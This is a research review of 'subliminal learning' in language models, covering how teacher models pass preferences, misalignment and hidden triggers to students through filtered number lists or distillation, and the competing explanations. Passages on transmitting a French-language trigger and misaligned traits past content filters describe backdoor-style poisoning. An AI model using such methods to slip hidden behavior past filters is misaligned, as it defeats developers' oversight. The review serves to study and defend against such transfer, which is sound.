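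The effect is still much stronger within the same model. The medians understate the difference because they leave out students that did not exceed the highest control, which were 3% of those with the same model and 81% of those with different initial weights and data order. The ratio between the medians also depends on the mix of animals. It was more than forty for the full mix but about nine for dogs alone, with medians of 49.0 and 5.6 points. An experimenter who tried one cross-model pair with one set of training settings would most likely see no effect, which could explain the original null result.

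Sharing the initial random weights recovered only part of the advantage of using the same model. In Pythia, it gave clearly stronger transfer than sharing only the data order, but in OLMo it made no detectable difference. Repeating the pretraining did not recover the full advantage either. When a new Pythia-160M was trained with the original random weights, data order and nominal settings, preferences transferred between it and the published model only about as well as they did with a model trained on the data in a different order. Small numerical differences can accumulate over 143,000 training steps, so two runs with the same setup may not produce the same starting point for fine-tuning.

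Tang and colleagues also gave the same teacher's numbers to students built on different models and tracked the students' preferences throughout training. The student that shared the teacher's model had the stronger preference at every measured step in 70 of 72 Pythia comparisons and all 15 OLMo comparisons. In the two exceptions, that student's preference peaked early and then declined, while the other student's kept rising and overtook it.

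The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after very long training, which also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. A developer would normally avoid these conditions. The control students deteriorated similarly without acquiring the preference, so deterioration alone doesn't explain the transfer. Statistical tests could detect transfer much earlier in training, and the OLMo students hardly deteriorated.

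### Transfer through the teacher's full probabilities

The same-model advantage disappeared when Tang and colleagues switched to on-policy distillation, in which students wrote continuations of ordinary passages and learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities. The teachers had acquired their preferences from about 8,000 synthetic documents that mentioned, for example, how much people love bears. Control students learned from teachers trained on documents without animals. A filter kept animal names and related words out of the students' training text.

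Among ten versions of Pythia-160M, every student gave the target animal a higher probability than its control did. Students that shared the teacher's base model had no consistent advantage. The method also worked between models of different sizes and families, including Pythia with another OLMo model and Qwen2.5 with Qwen3. Of 30 pairs of different models, 26 showed a clear average gain of at least two points. In 13 of the 30, the student developed a stronger preference than it did from a teacher built on its own base model.

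These students could learn the preference directly, because even when the text contains no animals, the teacher may give "bear" a slightly higher probability as the next word, and the student learns to copy it. To measure this, Tang and colleagues limited the loss to the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, then repeated the training with 43 animal-name tokens excluded. Transfer from Pythia-160M to itself fell sharply but didn't disappear, while transfer to Pythia-410M almost vanished.

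At least for that pair, most cross-model transfer seems to have been ordinary distillation of the animal's probability. This fits the older image experiments, where students that matched a teacher's class probabilities could learn to use those outputs without sharing its weights. The remaining same-model transfer is closer to what happens in the digit classifier with auxiliary outputs, although some of the remaining tokens may have been related to bears in meaning.

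### Good teachers and good students

Transfer between two models can depend heavily on which one is the teacher. In on-policy distillation, Pythia-160M passed its animal preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters about as well as to itself, but acquired little from any of them. Transfer through number lists was also sometimes stronger in one direction, even between models of the same size and architecture. How well a model teaches or learns a preference can vary with the animal.

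To separate the two roles, Tang and colleagues saved 13 versions of a Pythia model from different stages of pretraining and tried every combination of teacher and student. They could describe transfer from version t to version s approximately as

transfer ≈ a_t · b_s + c · exp(−|t − s|/L),

where a_t is the first version's strength as a teacher and b_s is the second's responsiveness as a student. The last term adds a bonus for versions from nearby stages, with c setting its size and L how quickly it fades. Across 13 such grids for Pythia, the formula explained 95% to 98% of the variation, and 90% to 97% when it had to predict combinations left out of the fit. It worked well for three of four OLMo models.

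Suppose version A has a teacher strength of 0.8 and a student responsiveness of 0.1, while B has 0.5 and 0.6. Ignoring the bonus, transfer is 0.48 from A to B, 0.05 from B to A, and 0.08 from A to itself. An experimenter who tested A only with a copy of itself would conclude that A's numbers carried almost no preference, when transfer was low because A responds weakly as a student.

The ability to pass on a preference and the ability to acquire one can also appear at different times. With on-policy distillation, a Pythia model could pass on a preference after 2,000 pretraining steps but acquired almost nothing from later versions, even though they had stronger preferences. By 4,000 steps it could do both. When one pair of models shows no transfer, the cause may therefore be a weak teacher or an unresponsive student rather than the lack of a shared starting point.

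### Evidence from larger models

Some recent work still argues that teacher and student language models need a shared starting point. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* attributes the signal to accidental connections in a model's weights, which a separately trained model wouldn't have. To test this, Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights of Gemma and Llama and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The change in animal preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama, whereas the noise should have weakened a signal that depended on meaningful associations.

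The result supports the idea that accidental connections are one route for the signal. It doesn't show that teacher and student must share a starting point, because they always had the same noise. Giving them different noise would test this more directly. The added noise could also have made the students easier to change in general.

The clearest recent null result comes from *Beyond Owls* (2026), in which a Qwen model that had learned to count letters wrote answers to ordinary instructions. Students built on the same Qwen model became better at counting letters after training on those answers, by 16.8 or 32.5 percentage points depending on the setup. But a Nemotron student trained on a Qwen teacher's answers scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. Nemotron could learn the skill, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%. However, the null result comes from a single pair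 tested in one direction, and results from the Pythia experiments varied greatly between pairs.

Other work reports transfer between model families through ordinary text, but the text may contain faint clues. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, examined a published set of answers from a teacher that preferred Catholicism. An earlier filter had removed visible references to the religion, but about one answer in 200 still contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". After stricter filtering of newly generated answers, students named Catholicism about half as often in one of the tests. Any model that associates such words with Catholicism could learn from them, so transfer through such text is weak evidence on whether teacher and student must share weights.

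Number lists leave much less room for such clues. Feng and colleagues had a Qwen2.5-7B model with a preference for cats write a million number sequences, then trained Qwen and Llama students on them. The Qwen students named the cat in 57% to 80% of their answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama students did so in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. Runs on 200,000 sequences, repeated with a second seed, showed a similar gap. Without a control Llama student trained on ordinary Qwen numbers, we can't tell how much of Llama's small increase came from the teacher's preference for cats.

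## What in the number sequences carries the trait

Number lists transmit preferences much more strongly between copies of the same model than between different models, so the signal seems to depend on the particular way a model connects numbers with animals. Researchers have proposed several explanations since 2025, and later experiments have challenged nearly all of them.

### Entangled tokens

Zur, Loftus and colleagues offered an early explanation in *It's Owl in the Numbers* (2025). A language model computes each token's logit as the dot product of the model's final hidden state and that token's output vector. The vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, but the hidden state has only a few thousand dimensions, so the output vectors can't all be perpendicular. Two tokens are entangled if raising the probability of one also raises that of the other.

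Suppose the output vectors are (1, 0) for "owl", (0.6, 0.8) for "087" and (−0.6, 0.8) for "412". A prompt about loving owls adds (1, 0) to the teacher's hidden state. This raises the logit for "owl" by 1 and the logit for "087" by 0.6, and lowers the logit for "412" by 0.6, so the teacher writes "087" slightly more often. If the student learns to write "087" more often by adding (0.6, 0.8) to its own hidden state, its logit for "owl" also rises by 0.6.

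To find entangled numbers, Zur and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B to love an animal, asked for its favorite, and looked for the most probable number among the possible answers. In the reverse test, telling the model "You love the number 23" raised its preference for cats from 1% to 90%. Prompts like this worked for 12 of 18 animals, while training on number lists worked for seven. Both methods worked for cats and penguins and failed for dogs and lions. For most animals, the entangled numbers were also more common in the lists from the teacher with that preference.

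The prompting test shows a connection between 23 and cats, but it puts the number in the model's input, so it doesn't show that the output vectors are responsible. In a more direct test, Zur and colleagues stopped GPT-4.1 nano from writing any token with a probability below 5%, which should exclude most entangled numbers. The success rate for owls fell from 60% to about 28%, so unlikely tokens seem to carry some but not all of the signal.

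*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* reports that transfer does not require entangled tokens or information leaked when a teacher occasionally samples unlikely tokens. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, students in that study still acquired the preference after training only on tokens that were not entangled. Nief and colleagues found that a preference for cats transferred best when the teacher always chose its most probable token, while one for eagles transferred better with more random sampling.

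Entanglement can still matter when students learn from the teacher's probabilities. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) left the preferred token out of the loss, and students acquired the preference anyway. The transfer collapsed when Madl made that token's output vector perpendicular to those of its entangled neighbors, but not when he made random edits of the same size.

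### Divergence tokens

*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* instead traces the signal to a small set of divergence tokens, where teachers with different preferences would write different things. Suppose a list begins "412, 87". A teacher that loves cats gives 305 a probability of 31% and 518 a probability of 30%, while one that loves owls gives them the reverse. This difference is small, but if both teachers write their most probable number, their lists differ. At most other positions they write the same number, so the student can't learn from it which animal its teacher loves.

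Leaving the divergence tokens out of the loss mostly removed the transfer. Training a single early layer of the student was enough to produce it, and small changes such as paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

The masking result locates the signal but doesn't explain why a student that learns to write 305 should start to prefer cats. Almost any explanation would predict this result, because the student can learn about the teacher's preference only where that preference changes what the teacher writes.

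### Steering vectors

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* proposes that the student learns one direction in its activations that accounts for both the numbers and the preference. Let h be a model's activations at a given layer, measured where its reply begins, and average over many number prompts x:

v_teacher = average of [h_original(trait prompt, x) − h_original(neutral prompt, x)]

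v_student = average of [h_student(neutral prompt, x) − h_original(neutral prompt, x)].

The first vector is the shift that the system prompt causes in the original model's activations, and the second is the shift that training causes in the student's. If the prompt shifts two activations by (2, 1) on average and training shifts them by (1, 0.5), the vectors point in the same direction, so their cosine is 1. In the experiments, the cosine rose steadily during training but stayed around 0.1 for control students trained on ordinary numbers.

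The researchers then added or removed each vector to test whether it caused the transfer.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove v_teacher while the prompted teacher writes its lists | Students acquire almost none of the preference |
| Add v_teacher to the original model, without the trait prompt, while it writes lists | Students acquire the preference |
| Add v_student to the original model | The model expresses the preference without any training |
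| Reset the trained student's activations along v_student to the original model's | More than half of the preference disappears |

They also used the vectors to predict which of 16 animals would transfer. The more often the original Qwen model named an animal with v_teacher added, the more often the trained student named it (a correlation of 0.75). Steering never made the model name raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of these transferred. Peacocks were an exception, since steering worked for them but they did not transfer after two epochs of training, although they did after ten.

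On this account, adding a vector for cats to a model changes what it writes about animals and, incidentally, which numbers it writes. Filtering removes any text about cats but leaves the effects on the numbers. A student can reproduce those effects by learning the vector, which also changes its answers about animals. Students even learned random vectors from a steered teacher's numbers, though they acquired no recognizable trait. The effects on numbers should differ between models, and adding OLMo's own trait vectors did make OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

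A single vector doesn't explain the whole effect. In Qwen, adding v_student did not fully reproduce the trained student's preference for cats, and the results were less clear after ten epochs than after two. Tang and colleagues also question whether steering strength predicts transfer. Across 102 Pythia teachers that preferred dogs, steering strength correlated with transfer at 0.80, but no detectable relationship remained after they accounted for how strongly each teacher preferred dogs. These teachers all preferred the same animal, so the finding doesn't refute the result for 16 animals, but it raises the possibility that some animals transfer better simply because the system prompt works better for them.

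*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* disagrees more directly. Hadley and Gultepe created a teacher by adding a steering vector at one layer. Its student's activations shifted in the vector's direction, most strongly at that layer. Students of system-prompted teachers showed no such peak, even though they acquired the preference at least as well. But the comparison vector came from requests such as "Tell me about cats", which may shift activations differently from an instruction to love cats.

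Their other test is harder to reconcile with the steering account. When they froze the student and trained only a steering vector on the lists, the vector transferred the preference from steered teachers, but not reliably from prompted ones. However, they tried only one layer in each of two models, and a system prompt changes activations at every layer.

### Accidental connections in the weights

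Hadley and Gultepe added noise to model weights, which nearly doubled transfer in Gemma and raised it by less in Llama. This suggests that the connection between numbers and animals is accidental rather than meaningful. The noise's standard deviation was 10% of each weight matrix's own in Gemma and 15% in Llama, where they added no noise to the attention weights. These were the largest amounts at which the models could still follow the instructions for writing lists.

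The noise barely changed the models' preferences before training, so the students didn't start out closer to the teacher's choice. If accidental connections carry the signal, the lists from a teacher that prefers lions need not resemble those from a teacher that prefers tigers.

Hadley and Gultepe acknowledge that the test shows sensitivity to noise but doesn't establish that accidental connections drive transfer in ordinary models. Their result is compatible with the steering account, because noise would also change the incidental effects of a steering vector.

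### Number frequencies

A teacher's preference might show up in how often it writes each number, or in how the numbers depend on the prompt and on one another. In earlier experiments, Cloud and colleagues shuffled numbers across a teacher's replies, which kept their frequencies but destroyed their order and connection to the prompts. Transfer fell sharply in GPT-4.1 nano, and *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* found the same in Qwen and Gemma. These results suggested that the frequencies carry little of the signal.

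Tang and colleagues reached a different result with small base models:

1. Collect the first number from each of a biased teacher's 10,000 replies and count how often each number appears.
2. Take lists written by the original model, keeping their prompts and lengths.
3. Replace every number in those lists with an independent random draw that follows the teacher's frequencies.
4. Train a new student on the result.

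In Pythia-160M, the average probability of "dog" was 73.0% after training on the teacher's real lists, 45.9% after training on the random draws and 1.1% in the controls. Training on the random draws preserved (45.9 − 1.1)/(73.0 − 1.1), or 62%, of the transfer. Across four animals and three versions of Pythia, this share ranged from 40% to 92%. In four OLMo models, with elephants as the preferred animal, it was only 5% to 36%.

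Transfer depends on which numbers the teacher uses most, as well as on how unevenly it uses them. Tang and colleagues randomly reassigned the frequencies among numbers of the same digit length, so that a different number became the most common. Transfer fell in all six comparisons, and was close to the control level in five.

The Pythia teachers also wrote unusually short replies, which weakens the contrast with the shuffling experiments. In the main comparison, their real lists averaged only 1.0 to 1.2 numbers, so there was hardly any order to destroy. The random lists contained about ten numbers, which gave the student more draws from the teacher's frequencies. When Tang and colleagues cut the random lists to a single number, 29% of the transfer remained instead of 62%. Teachers that wrote longer lists also tended to lose more of their transfer in this test. Frequencies can evidently carry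 a preference by themselves, but transfer through the longer lists of instruction-tuned models may depend more on context.

### Whether the effect is an artifact of LoRA

Nief and colleagues argue that number lists transmit preferences only because researchers usually fine-tune the student with LoRA, whose rank limits how complex the change in the weights can be. With a teacher that had a preference for wolves, transfer peaked at rank 32. Students named the wolf in only 1.0% of answers at rank 2 and 10.3% at rank 512. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and the preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights.

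The earlier comparison used the same learning rate for every rank, although lower ranks need higher rates in this setup. Feng and colleagues instead chose the rate that produced the strongest preference at each rank, excluding students that no longer wrote coherent text. Transfer then declined steadily as rank increased, rather than rising and falling. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that loved cats, students named the cat in 87% of answers at rank 1 and in 3% after full fine-tuning. Choosing the rates this way favors transfer.

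They then showed that other restrictions on training have a similar effect. With 10,000 lists, a rank-256 student barely acquired the preference, but when large weights were penalized, it acquired the preference at least about as strongly as an unpenalized rank-8 student. Training on more lists also helped, but repeating the same lists was not an adequate substitute. Full fine-tuning transferred the preference too, but it needed orders of magnitude more data than rank-2 training.

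Feng and colleagues suspect that these restrictions favor simpler solutions, and that simpler solutions express the preference more strongly. A student could fit the teacher's numbers through many small, separate adjustments or through one broad shift toward cats. A low rank leaves less room for separate adjustments, and a large variety of lists is harder to fit with them.

Tang and colleagues provide a second counterexample. In Pythia-160M, full fine-tuning transferred preferences with plain stochastic gradient descent but not with AdamW, a standard optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* had concluded that language models need an adaptive optimizer for such transfer. With LoRA, plain gradient descent worked at least as well as AdamW once Tang and colleagues raised its learning rate several hundredfold. Strong transfer in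 these runs also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

LoRA is therefore not necessary, although it makes a very large difference with a typical amount of data. Nief and colleagues also found that transfer depends on the system prompt, and this second main finding doesn't rely on the disputed comparison of ranks. The table shows how often rank-32 students named the wolf. The original model named it 8.9% of the time. The Qwen and ChatGPT prompts each tell the model that it is a helpful assistant with that name.

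| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

A student that names the wolf very often under one prompt can name it at a normal rate, or less often than before, under another. The prompt also affects which ranks work. At rank 1, students named the wolf in 1.2% of answers with the Qwen prompt and in 38.9% with a version that mentioned Claude and its developer, Anthropic.

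To find where this dependence comes from, Nief and colleagues applied the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt. This recovered most of the preference for cats and eagles, while applying it everywhere else produced very little. With an empty system prompt, the effect was concentrated on the formatting tokens that appear in every conversation. The most important changes were in the first half of the network, which fits the earlier finding that training one early layer is enough.

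These results are also compatible with the steering account. The student may add a vector at familiar prompt tokens, and attention can then carry it to later tokens. Below rank 64, keeping only the strongest direction of the learned correction recovered most of the effect.

### The topic without the sentiment

A student that names cats more often may have learned to like them, or may only have become more likely to mention them. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, tested this with Qwen3-VL, a model that processes text and images. They trained each student on 100,000 number lists and no images, then showed it pictures unrelated to the teacher's favorite. In 53 of 56 students, the internal representations of those pictures had moved toward those of pictures of the favorite. For animals and colors, the average shift was about 5% of the distance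 between the representations of the favorite and those of other things in its category.

The shift was about the same whether the teacher loved the subject, hated it or just thought about it. In written answers, the effect of the teacher's sentiment varied by subject. Students of teachers that hated cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of teachers that loved cats and 8% for the original model. But students named crimson as a favorite color in only 3% of answers when the teacher hated it, compared with 65% when the teacher loved it. The lists can therefore carry sentiment for some subjects, but for cats they seem to carry mainly the topic.

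Amjith and colleagues also measured the student's average change on text tokens and added it as a constant vector to every token in the original model. This moved the image representations toward the favorite by about twice as much as training had. A shift this general supports the steering account and would explain how training on numbers can affect pictures. Training on numbers also changed what a separate image generator drew when it used the student to read its prompts. With a student whose teacher loved cats, the share of pictures showing cats was 8.9 percentage points higher for the prompt "My favorite cute creature." Colors and art styles hardly changed.

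### Which explanations fit together

Many of these explanations concern different steps in the same process. Entanglement and accidental connections may explain why a preference changes a teacher's numbers. Divergence tokens and number frequencies describe where the change appears in the lists, and a steering vector describes what the student learns from it. Madl also argues that the explanations are not mutually exclusive, because different experiments can transmit a trait in different ways.

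Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, connect the data to the student's internal change. For each number prompt p and reply r, they calculate

G = log P(r | trait prompt, p) − average of log P(r | neutral prompt, p).

A reply with a log-probability of −20.0 under the owl prompt and −20.3 under neutral prompts has a gap of 0.3. Individual gaps can be negative, but the expected gap for replies that the prompted teacher wrote is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never below zero. Replies with a large gap best reveal the teacher's preference, much like divergence tokens.

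The gap barely predicted how far one training step would move a student toward the trait, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.27. Liu and colleagues then sorted the replies into ten groups by gap and trained a separate student on each group. After 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average gap and its student's movement was 0.77 to 0.85. Averaging explains part of the increase because it removes most of the noise in individual replies, but the results are still consistent with a weak signal that accumulates.

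Liu and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which they penalized students for moving too far in the trait's direction during training on a misaligned teacher's number lists. With the penalty, the share of malicious answers fell from 29.55% to 6.45%, and students lost little accuracy on the number task.

Preferences can transfer without entangled tokens, without LoRA and without an adaptive optimizer, so none of these is always required. Researchers still disagree about whether a single steering vector can capture what students learn from a prompted teacher, and about how much of the signal depends on the order of the numbers. Experiments that use the same models and lists of the same length could help settle both questions.

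## Where the earlier results predict trait transfer and where they do not

Earlier distillation did not always use optimized inputs, so optimization doesn't separate it from trait transfer. Brockers and colleagues use this distinction to set trait transfer apart from data-free distillation, and it holds for the methods they cite, by Lopes and colleagues and by Yin and colleagues. But Nayak and colleagues had already distilled from plain noise, as had Raikwar and Mishra, whose paper is in Brockers and colleagues' bibliography.

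In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe draw a comparison with "dark knowledge", the surprising information that students can infer from a teacher's soft labels. The comparison only partly fits. When Hinton and colleagues' teacher gave an image of a 2 a slightly higher probability of being a 3, the image did look a little like a 3, and any student could use that information. Hadley and Gultepe think number lists carry a preference through accidental connections, which help only a student that has the same connections. The lists also consist of sampled tokens, not soft labels.

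Resemblance does play some part in number lists, however. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers one of 30 favorite colors, cities or animals and measured how much training changed the student's probability of each of the 30 answers. In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favorite. That share would be about 97% if the favorite had no special effect, so the teacher's preference did transfer, but imprecisely. When the teacher loved vermilion, the student's probability of "red" rose by a factor of roughly 50,000 relative to a control, while that of "vermilion" rose by only 17%.

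Gains tended to be larger for answers related to the teacher's favorite. Hadley and Gultepe's account doesn't predict this, since it doesn't require similar teachers to produce similar lists. Accidental connections may still determine which numbers stand for reddish colors in a given model. Zhao and Zhong always used the same base model for teacher and student, so they didn't test whether a different base model could read those numbers.

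### Matching the tested output or a different one

In data-free distillation, the student learns to match the same outputs that the experimenter later tests, whereas in trait transfer it learns to match other outputs. The linear model below shows how much this difference matters. The calculation is a new illustration, not a published result, although its main fraction, m/d, also appears in an appendix by Brockers and colleagues.

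Suppose a hidden layer of d units computes Wx from an input x, and each output is a weighted sum of those units. Teacher and student have the same fixed output weights. The teacher's training leaves its hidden weights at W_T. The student starts at W_S and learns by gradient descent to match m auxiliary outputs with random weights. It ends at

W = W_S + Q(W_T − W_S)P.

P projects onto the input directions in the transfer set, as in the earlier formula for a linear student. Q projects onto the directions in the hidden layer that affect the matched outputs. Noise soon spans every input direction, so P changes nothing here. The m random outputs respond to only m of the d hidden directions, so Q keeps m/d of any difference on average. The student's average task output on a test input is therefore

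(1 − m/d) · (its own output before training) + (m/d) · (the teacher's output).

For example, let d be 256, and suppose training raises the teacher's logit for "7" on some image from 1 to 11.

| Auxiliary outputs | Student with the teacher's start (logit 1) | Student with a different start (logit −2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.39 | −1.49 |
| 128 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| 256 | 11 | 11 |

With ten auxiliary outputs, the student that starts from the same weights as the teacher recovers 3.9% of the teacher's change. This share varies with the random weights, with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points if the teacher's change lies along the output weights for "7". The logit of any digit whose output weights are perpendicular to those for "7" also shifts by about 1.2% of the change, in a random direction. A student can therefore often pick the right digit after recovering very little of the teacher's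 change, provided its starting logits are small.

If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, its own initial weights supply the other 96.1% of its output. This makes a preference especially hard to detect, because a preference is a small change. Suppose training raises the teacher's logit for "owl" only from 1 to 1.5, and the student's logit starts at 4. After training on ten auxiliary outputs, the student's logit falls by about 0.10, while that of a control student trained on the original teacher's outputs falls by about 0.12. The preference has added 0.02, the same amount as with a shared start, but the effect can only be seen by comparing the student with the control.

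*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports a test in which something similar may have happened. Qwen students trained on numbers from OLMo teachers named the teacher's favorite animal less often than the original Qwen did, with rates falling from 2.0% to 1.2% for cats, 10.1% to 5.2% for dogs and 8.4% to 2.6% for tigers. A general drop like this could hide a small gain, but in the linear model the average gain is zero when two models have unrelated output weights, so there may have been no gain.

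If the student matches the logit for "7" itself, one output is enough, because Q keeps the direction that the test depends on. The student's logit then reaches 11 from any starting weights, provided the inputs span every direction. This is why students in the older experiments could start with fresh random weights, and why the researchers concentrated on finding better inputs.

Real networks can do more than the linear model predicts. With a single auxiliary output, the linear model's logits could change in only one pattern, enough to distinguish about two digits, but Brockers and colleagues reached about 83% accuracy with one such output. Training a deep network to match one output also changes its earlier layers, which affects many hidden units at once. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* derives a related limit for deep networks, showing that in a single training step on one noise image, the signal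 passes through a matrix whose rank can't exceed the number of auxiliary outputs.

### A point-by-point comparison

| | Earlier distillation | Trait transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Output tested | The one the student matched | Usually a different one |
| Who writes the data | The experimenter or a generator supplies inputs, and the teacher labels them | Usually the teacher writes the text, which supplies both inputs and labels |
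| Coverage | Inputs must reach all the teacher's classes | A few hundred texts can be enough for a preference |
| Sampled or hard labels | Usually a modest loss | Anything from a modest loss to complete failure |
| What the student learns | Most of a skill, often from random weights | Usually a small shift in a capable model |
| Queries | Typically tens of thousands, but millions for some black-box methods | Hundreds of texts with soft labels, usually 10,000 or more with sampled tokens |
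| Architecture | Often differs between teacher and student | Works best within one model, unless the student sees the probabilities of trait words |

The first row explains much of the last one, but the others need separate explanations.

**Who writes the data.** Students have also acquired traits from text they wrote themselves, so the teacher doesn't have to write the data. When it does, the signal is more fragile. Ma and colleagues shuffled the words of generated film reviews with little loss, because the teacher could label the shuffled text. In a number list, the tokens are the labels, so shuffling separates each label from the context that produced it. Hadley and Gultepe add that such small changes would break a nearly random mapping from traits to numbers.

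In the image experiments, more queries helped mainly when the new inputs were different. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether trait transfer through number lists takes so many lists because the student needs varied inputs or because sampled tokens are noisy. They gave the teacher its trait with a known steering vector and trained only a vector in the student, so they could compare the two directly. When the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities, a few hundred lists were enough to recover the teacher's vector almost perfectly. With sampled tokens, recovery was much less accurate, even with tens of thousands of lists.

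The first training step gave no hint of this difference. Soft and sampled labels moved the student in nearly the same direction, and in both cases it was far from the teacher's. Some directions in a model's activations affect its numbers strongly and others weakly, so training recovers the strong ones first. Let λ measure the strength of a direction's effect. If training on N sampled tokens continues long enough, the variance of the error in that direction approaches

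1/(Nλ).

With 1,000 tokens, the typical error is about 0.03 for a direction with λ = 1 but 0.32 for one with λ = 0.01. Reducing the error in the λ = 0.01 direction to 0.03 takes 100,000 tokens. Repeating the same tokens doesn't help, because their sampling errors stay the same.

With more data, training could run longer before noise outweighed the remaining signal. The best stopping point moved from step 100 with 500 lists to step 880 with 8,000. New answers to the same 500 prompts helped as much as answers to new prompts. By contrast, an image classifier normally gives the same soft label each time it is run on the same picture, so repeating the query would give a student no new information.

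This student had only 3,584 numbers to learn and shared every other weight with its teacher, so coverage was easy. Tang and colleagues found something similar in a less restricted setting, where students adjusted LoRA weights to match the teacher's full probabilities. A few hundred distinct texts, reused many times, gave about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 texts gave.

**A whole skill or a shift in disposition.** The students in the earlier experiments could learn to read digits from scratch. The closest test for language models is in *Beyond Owls*. A teacher built on Qwen learned from 50,000 examples to imitate a small network with random weights, which turns four whole numbers into four others. The teacher then continued 250,000 lists of words and answered 10,000 ordinary instructions. A filter removed digits, and any words that appear in the task's prompt, from both the text and the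 probabilities that the student matched.

| | Share of variance explained (R²) | Answers in the right format |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.1% |
| Best linear formula | 0.27 | – |
| Student, sampled tokens | 0.00 | 100% |
| Student, teacher's 32 likeliest tokens | 0.38 | 100% |
| Teacher | 0.92 | – |

From sampled tokens, the student learned to answer with four numbers, but not which numbers to give. Using the format is a simple disposition, while applying the rule is a skill the original model lacked. Training on sampled tokens did improve letter counting in the same study, but the original model already counted correctly 27.3% of the time. The experimenters repeated the number task with two other random networks and found weaker effects, so even the 0.38 may be a favorable case.

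The student had also learned more than a single direction could represent. A steering vector optimized directly for the task matched the student on ordinary test inputs, with an R² of 0.39. On inputs unlike the training examples, the vector's R² fell to 0.11, while the student's was 0.29.

Earlier studies found it difficult to pass hidden triggers from teacher to student through text, and doing so still takes many queries. In *Beyond Owls*, a teacher learned to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on the teacher's most likely tokens for 90,000 number lists, the student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's. A version with sampled tokens used 4.5 million lists. Hong and colleagues' student image models often acquired a trigger that worked more than 90% of the time, but they trained on the same class probabilities that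 the trigger controls.

### The case for continuity and the case for a break

The best evidence that trait transfer works like earlier distillation comes from students trained on all of the teacher's next-token probabilities. Tang and colleagues found that when a teacher has a favorite animal, tokens related to that animal appear among its ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as they do for the original model. Students can copy these probabilities directly, much as Hinton and colleagues' student learned about 3s from images of other digits. This copying seems to account for most of the transfer from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M.

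Zhao and Zhong cite another precedent from Behrens and Zdeborová, who found that soft labels can reveal examples the teacher memorized but the student was not trained on. The experiments with poisoned image teachers also showed that a student can acquire hidden behavior from harmless-looking inputs. In all these cases, the student is trained on the teacher's full probabilities, so a small change in the teacher can affect every label.

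Number lists with sampled tokens are harder to explain this way. The word "owl" is never the correct next token in such a list, so p is zero for "owl" and the gradient on its logit, q − p, is positive. Each training step therefore has the direct effect of lowering that logit slightly at every position. If the student still comes to prefer owls, the preference must arise indirectly, through changes in weights that affect both numbers and animals.

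The random-network task is stronger evidence for a break because it involves a skill. The student was tested on digits, but the loss excluded them, so it was never trained to match the outputs it needed. It still did better than the best linear formula. The digit classifiers with auxiliary outputs are a simpler example of the same result.

A student that acquires a preference by matching the teacher's probabilities for animal names is doing ordinary distillation on unusual inputs, even if this is called subliminal learning. The older experiments did not test whether a student can acquire the preference from sampled numbers. The division between what the earlier results predict and what they don't therefore doesn't exactly match the division between work done before and after 2025.

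### What a reader could have predicted in 2021

By the end of 2021, a reader could have predicted that a language model would learn something from meaningless data. Krishna and colleagues had copied text classifiers with random words, and Nayak and colleagues had used noise and photos of house numbers. They could also have predicted that a student that sees the teacher's full probabilities would learn about a subject even if every mention of it were removed from the data. Hinton and colleagues had shown this in 2015 with a student that learned to recognize most handwritten 3s without seeing one in training.

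Earlier results also suggested that soft labels would work better, but not by how much. Chen and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Menon and colleagues, which showed that replacing sampled labels with the teacher's probabilities can reduce the variance of the student's training objective. Hard labels had barely hurt Krishna and colleagues' text classifiers, though, and had worked better than soft ones in Kim and Rush's translation experiments. Those results gave little reason to expect that hard labels would reduce an R² of 0.38 to zero.

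Earlier results would have given mixed predictions about which inputs work best. Image students had generally learned more from photographs than from noise, so photographs would have seemed safer for the auxiliary-output experiment. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* reports that noise worked better for digit classifiers and argues that it stimulates more of the network. Structured images may affect the student's weights in ways that have little to do with the digits. However, Kulkarni and colleagues had observed in 2017 that noise suits fully connected networks better than convolutional ones. This fits Brockers and colleagues' later finding that their convolutional student needed smoother noise.

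There was also little theory to guide a prediction. Nayak and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how or why images so far from the training data transferred knowledge effectively. A reader could have extended their results by analogy to other students tested on the outputs they were trained to match, but the results did not imply that training on one set of outputs would teach a useful skill expressed through another.

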